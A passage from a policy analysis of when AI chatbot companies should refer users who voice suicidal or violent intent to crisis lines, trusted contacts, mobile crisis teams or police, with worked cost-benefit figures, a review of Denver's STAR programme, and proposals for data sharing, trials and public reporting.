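The assumption about holds matters most. At the low end of the Allegheny estimate, a hold does 30 days of harm instead of 150, and the mobile team passes, but police still fail, with an H of 3.2 days. The risk of being killed adds little to the total: even the highest rate calculated earlier would add only about 1.2 days. Alerting a trusted contact fails if friends prevent fewer than one in 50 of the deaths.

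Police become the best choice when an attempt is about to happen. If a user writes that they have loaded a gun, q might be one in ten, and officers who arrive quickly might prevent half the deaths. The expected benefit is then 750 days, about 80 times H.

Threats to other people also change the result. If an attack would kill two people and a police visit prevents one attack in five, B is 6,000 days. Officers who expect an attacker are more likely to use force or make an arrest, so let H be ten times as large, at 92 days. A referral then passes the test if the chance of a real plot is above about 1 in 65. In the earlier liability example, referring the 900 people with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous passes, and referring the 9,000 with a 0.5 per cent chance fails. A company should apply the test to the most doubtful case it refers, because thousands of referrals can fail even when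 the average passes.

H also rises with the number of referrals. A crisis team with a free evening loses little by making an unnecessary visit, but when it is fully booked, each visit delays someone else's. A threshold that works for one company may therefore be too low if five companies adopt it.

### When each recipient is a poor choice

| Recipient | Speed | Consent | Hours and capacity | Main harm |
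|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Usually under a minute by phone, sometimes over ten by text | The user decides whether to make contact | Always open, but short of staff in some states | A counsellor may send police |
| Trusted contact | Minutes, if the contact sees the message | The user chooses the person but not the moment | One person, who may be asleep | Lost trust, or a panicked 911 call |
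| Mobile crisis team | Depends on distance and shifts | Nobody asks the user first | Closed at night in many places | Strangers at the door, and sometimes a trip to hospital |
| Police | Minutes, if the dispatcher treats the call as urgent | None | Always open, but other callers may wait | Force, arrest or a hold |

A crisis number is not enough for somebody who has already taken pills and may soon pass out. It is worth showing to almost everyone else, but they may stop reading it if it appears constantly. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that California's new law will lead chatbots to spam users with the 988 number at any hint of distress, or to end the conversation. This is a prediction by an opponent of the law, and chatbots still often leave the number out.

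A bill analysed by the California State Assembly would require a companion chatbot to refer a user to 988 the first time they credibly express an intention to harm themselves or someone else. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Escalating is sensible because two messages are better evidence than one, but the pause is harder to defend. If the review took an hour, OpenAI's target for possible suicide cases, someone who had mentioned suicide twice would get no reply for an hour.

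A trusted contact is a dangerous choice if that person is abusing the user. Suppose one alert in 50 goes to an abuser, and the abuser's reaction is as bad for the user as losing two months of life. That adds 1.2 days to H, enough to make the alert fail in the worked example. A company can reduce this risk by asking users every few months whether the contact is still right, since partners separate and friends fall out. It could also ask just before it sends an alert, though a user who wants to be left alone can say no.

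Some users have nobody suitable to name. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. One worried that friends get tired of someone who always complains, but wished for a person to talk to instead of a bot. Others had lost their therapist and their friends when they moved for work or study. The sample is small and the researchers chose it for variety, so it can't show how many users are in this position.

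Crisis teams are a poor choice when the person has a weapon or needs urgent medical treatment, as are police when the only evidence is that someone is very unhappy. There is also little help available for a user who is moving towards violence but is far below the threshold for a police report. A tool being developed in New Zealand would direct ChatGPT users who show signs of violent extremism to human and AI support, according to Firstpost's *ChatGPT users showing extremist tendencies may soon be redirected* (2026). If users can refuse the support, the threshold could be low because a mistake would do them little harm, but the most committed extremists would probably refuse it.

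### What mobile crisis teams have achieved

*A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) is the best study of sending health workers instead of police. It evaluated the first six months of STAR, a Denver programme that began in June 2020 and was modelled on an older one in Eugene, Oregon. A mental health clinician and a paramedic drove a van to 911 calls in eight of the city's 36 police precincts. The calls included welfare checks, suicidal callers, intoxication and trespassing. Dispatchers did not send the van if there was evidence of weapons, threats, violence or a serious medical need.

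The team responded to 748 incidents, nearly six per shift, and never had to call the police for help. About a third of the requests came from police officers. The pilot cost $208,141, or about $280 per incident.

Dee and Pyne compared the change in recorded crime in the eight precincts with the change in the other 28. Their model was

log of offences = precinct effect + month effect + θ × (STAR active)

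where the last term is 1 for a precinct and month with the programme and 0 otherwise. For the minor offences that the programme was meant to affect, such as trespassing and disorderly conduct, θ was −0.41, which means a fall of 34 per cent. The margin of error runs from about 24 to 42 per cent. More serious crime did not change detectably.

Part of the fall came from record-keeping. Only police record offences, so a drunk man whom the van took home didn't appear in the figures, while an officer might have cited him. The man still benefits, because he avoids a court date. Dee and Pyne argue that crime itself also fell, because the drop of 1,376 offences was larger than the 1,047 that police would normally have recorded at 748 such incidents. But at the low end of the margin of error the drop was only about 970, which changes in recording could explain entirely. Their stronger evidence is that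 minor offences also fell when the van wasn't running.

The pilot also began within days of the large protests over the murder of George Floyd. If the protests led officers in central Denver to make fewer minor arrests, the study would wrongly attribute some of that drop to the van.

The study did not measure anyone's health, so it can't show whether the team prevented suicides. It also doesn't cover most of the people OpenAI now reports to police, because dispatchers would not have sent the team to someone who threatened to kill another person. The results are more relevant to users who write about suicide and have no weapon, but a chatbot company would be sending the team to people who hadn't called 911 and whom nobody had seen in distress.

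People who have met these teams tend to like them. *They made me feel like I mattered* reports interviews with 20 homeless people in San Francisco, nearly all of whom preferred the city's crisis team to traditional first responders. Some valued practical help such as food. But a chatbot user at home may be shocked by a visit, whereas a homeless person in a public place may be used to officials approaching them.

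Services called "mobile crisis teams" differ widely. *Restructuring Crisis Response Programs as Civilian-Led*, a review of the research, separates traditional teams of clinicians from newer civilian-led teams designed to work without police. Traditional teams differ in who dispatches them and how closely they work with officers. A company that chooses a crisis team to avoid involving the police therefore needs to ask the local team whether officers accompany it.

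### Where and when a team can come

Denver's van ran from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, or 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Many teams have longer hours, but a company can't count on finding one at night. *Availability of Mobile Crisis Services in Mental Health Facilities* (Anderson, Spivak and Kennedy Hendricks, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 44 states supported mobile crisis teams, 24 had them statewide and 20 had teams that worked around the clock. Only a third of states monitored what happened to the people the teams saw.

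Anderson and colleagues found that 20.8 per cent of 9,036 American mental health facilities offered mobile crisis services. The share ranged from 7 per cent in Maine to 86 per cent in South Carolina. These percentages are a poor guide to coverage, since one facility's team can serve a whole county and ten other facilities nearby may not need one. The figures also date from 2022, just after the federal government began to pay more of the cost of these services.

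A company would need to maintain a current directory of teams by county, with their hours and the kinds of call they accept. If no team is available at 2 a.m., the worst response is to send police automatically. In the worked example, someone whose case isn't strong enough for a team is even further from the threshold for police. Unless the danger is immediate, the company should show the crisis number and ask the team to call in the morning.

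### Whether a separate body should decide

Some proposals would take part of this decision away from the companies. Diab, for example, considers a triage commission whose trained threat assessors would decide which of the companies' reports reach the police. Its precedents include the Canadian body for suspicious transactions and the "digital services coordinators" that oversee large platforms in the European Union. The coordinators are a weaker precedent because they supervise companies rather than investigate users.

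Diab objects that the commission would still be working from fragments of conversation, without the context of the person's life. That is true if the commission sees only what the company sends. Assessors with access to police and medical records would have the missing context, but the government would then be combining private chats with health records, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong.

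Even a commission that saw only fragments could reduce the number of mistaken police visits. In the earlier violence example, human review left 81 real plotters and 500 harmless people. If the commission dismissed 80 per cent of the harmless people and kept 90 per cent of the plotters, police would receive 173 reports instead of 581, and the share concerning real plotters would rise from 14 to 42 per cent.

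But the commission would also dismiss eight plotters. At 6,000 days each, this would lose about 48,000 days, while sparing 400 harmless people a police visit would save about 37,000. Under these assumptions, the commission does more harm than good unless it keeps at least 92 per cent of the plotters. Diab's objection therefore matters most for the cases the commission dismisses, since a fragment that looks harmless may come from somebody the police already know.

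The Center on Tech Policy at New York University proposes leaving the decision to the companies. Its framework, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, would require chatbot companies to keep, publish and follow a policy for dealing with violent planning. They would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after human review, and could use their own judgment about material that is worrying but not clearly illegal. 988 would be a possible route for users in crisis. Companies would have no general duty to monitor, and would be assessed on whether they carry out their policy in good faith.

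This deals well with vague liability, because a company that followed its published policy would have less reason to report everyone. But it could also protect a company that faithfully followed a weak policy of its own. The word "specific" would probably exclude the Tumbler Ridge account. 988 may not be the right place to refer violent users, because its counsellors specialise in suicide and emotional distress.

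The two proposals could work together. A published policy would let outsiders check what companies send, and a commission could tell the companies which of their reports were useful. Companies currently get little such feedback.

### What information to pass on

Someone who responds to a referral needs the user's exact words, the time they were written, and any mention of a weapon or drug. The responder also needs the reviewer's reasons for doubt, for example that the user writes thrillers. Police should also receive the chatbot's replies to the worrying messages. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer says these were missing from his client's case. A staff member who knows the case should be reachable at any hour.

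Most of a chat history should stay with the company. A user may have discussed an affair, an abortion or their sexuality, and none of this helps an officer decide whether to visit. If investigators later need more, they can ask for it through the usual legal process.

People disagree about how much a responder should know or share. *Organising, sustaining, experiencing and integrating mental health crisis care for children* covers a joint health and police service in England and Wales for people aged 16 and over. One young person praised the staff but disliked that they shared everything with the family doctor. One parent was frustrated that the staff couldn't see earlier treatment notes. When there is time, a company can avoid some of this conflict by asking the user what it may tell a counsellor.

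A trusted contact needs advice more than information. If a message says only that a friend may be in distress, the contact could call 911 immediately. A better message would suggest calling the friend first, explain how to ask about suicide, and say when to call 911.

### How police end up at the wrong door

A company may know a user's billing address and IP address. The billing address can be years old or belong to a parent. An IP address often gives only a rough area, and a user who hides it may seem to be in another country. If one in ten of OpenAI's roughly 800 police referrals a year led to the wrong address, officers would visit about 80 uninvolved households a year.

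The referral should therefore state where each address came from and when somebody last confirmed it. Police might reasonably force a door if the user gave the address an hour ago, but they shouldn't do so because of a three-year-old billing record. If the user is suicidal, the simplest check is to ask them where they are.

Impersonation can also send police to the wrong person. A hoaxer may pretend to work for an AI company, but police can catch this by calling the company on a number they already have. It is harder to stop someone who types out a plan for a massacre from a chatbot account opened in an enemy's name, or on a flatmate's unlocked phone. The company's staff would report the plan in good faith, and police would trust the report because it came from a real company.

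Before naming anyone, reviewers should check whether the account has an ordinary history and whether the payment details, device and location fit the person. A day-old account that contains only a detailed confession deserves suspicion. But real attackers also open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator did, so the company should still refer such a case and state its doubts clearly.

### What to tell the user

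The company should usually tell a suicidal user before it sends an alert, and ChatGPT already warns users that an alert may be sent. The warning should say who will be contacted and what that person will be told, and it should let the user suggest someone better. A user who is warned might turn off their phone or attempt suicide sooner. If an attempt seems to have started, the company should send help before warning the user.

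Warning a user who threatens other people is more dangerous, because they could hide a weapon or bring an attack forward. The company could tell them afterwards, for example after 90 days unless the police show that telling them would endanger someone. A harmless user could then at least ask the company to correct the report, and the police to note the correction, before the report influences another encounter.

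### Connecting a call instead of showing a number

If a chatbot only gives a crisis number, a user who may be exhausted or ashamed still has to contact the service and explain everything again. The chatbot could instead offer a button that opens a text conversation with a counsellor or places a call. It could also offer to send the counsellor a short summary that the user has read and approved. The chatbot should keep talking to the user until the counsellor replies.

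No study has tested whether this helps. None of the 53 users in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline, so helpline use could rise a lot. A company could randomly show half of its distressed users a helpline number and the other half a button, then compare how many in each group reach a counsellor.

If the button worked, it would put more pressure on crisis lines. Raising the share of users who contact 988 from 1 to 10 per cent would add about 70,000 contacts a month, according to the earlier table. A company should introduce the button only where the local centre has spare capacity, and should fund some of the extra counsellors.

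### What to measure and publish

| Measure | Who has the data | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals by recipient, country and reason | The company | Shows which services carry the load |
| Share confirmed, ruled out or unresolved | Police and crisis teams | Shows whether the threshold is right |
| Visits made, and people not found | Police and crisis teams | Reveals poor location data |
| Force, injuries and arrests | Police | Measures harm during visits |
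| Holds and their length | Hospitals | The largest harm in the worked example |
| Deaths within a year | Death registries | Shows whether the people referred survive |
| Answer rates and hang-ups before and after a change | Crisis lines | Measures harm to other callers |

Unresolved cases need their own category, because a company that left them out would probably overstate its accuracy.

Some of these measures are imprecise when there are few cases. With 200 referrals and clear outcomes, a company could estimate the share that were right to within about seven percentage points. But even if nobody died during 800 police visits, the risk of death could be as high as one in 270 visits.

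Most of the figures belong to other organisations, so a company should agree with them how to share data before its first referral. A research institute could match referrals to hospital and death records without showing the company any individual's result.

### A trial with a limit and a stopping rule

A company that wants to start referring suicidal users to mobile crisis teams could first run the process without sending any referrals. Software and reviewers would identify the users they would have referred, and users would continue to see the crisis number. This would show how many cases to expect in each county.

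The second stage would begin in a few counties whose teams had agreed to it. If the company started the counties in random order, the later ones would serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. Each county's team would set a weekly limit, perhaps ten referrals, based on its spare time, and should also be able to pause referrals on a busy night. If more people qualify than the limit allows, the company should refer those most likely to benefit rather than the first ten.

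The company should publish its stopping rule in advance, or it will be tempted to explain away bad results. Suppose it hopes that responders will find someone in urgent need of help in 20 per cent of visits, and thinks that 5 per cent would be too few. It could stop if responders found fewer than five such people in the first 50 visits. A programme with a true rate of 20 per cent would have a 2 per cent chance of being stopped, and one with a true rate of 5 per cent would have a 10 per cent chance of continuing.

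The decision rule can also set a limit on holds. If the company refers only people with at least a 1 per cent chance of dying by suicide within a year, the expected benefit of a team visit in the worked example is 7.5 days or more. Subtracting the 0.75 days of other harm leaves enough benefit to offset the harm from judgment-call holds if they happen in at most 4.5 per cent of visits. Six or more such holds in the first 50 visits would be good reason to stop. If anyone dies or is seriously injured during a visit, the trial should pause until outsiders have reviewed the incident.

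A trial of this size could show whether people received care in the following month, whether they would want the same response again, and whether they stopped confiding in the chatbot. It would be too small to show whether referrals prevent suicides.

### What OpenAI has promised for 2027

OpenAI's Community Safety Report will be much less demanding than this. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and other safety problems, and include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has promised to cover the effectiveness of its safeguards but hasn't said how it will measure this. It hasn't committed to publishing how many accounts it bans or how many chats it ends automatically, and it hasn't announced a limit on referrals or a stopping rule.

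Anonymised examples can help outsiders understand a threshold, especially if they include cases that reviewers found difficult. A company that chooses its own examples will prefer successes, so a random sample of referrals would be more informative. OpenAI could also include cases it decided not to refer, since Tumbler Ridge was one of them.

OpenAI already publishes regular counts of government requests for user data. Its transparency page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about five a month. In the third quarter, OpenAI reported users to police on its own initiative about 67 times a month. It could add a count of these referrals to the same page without waiting for the police to tell it how each case ended.
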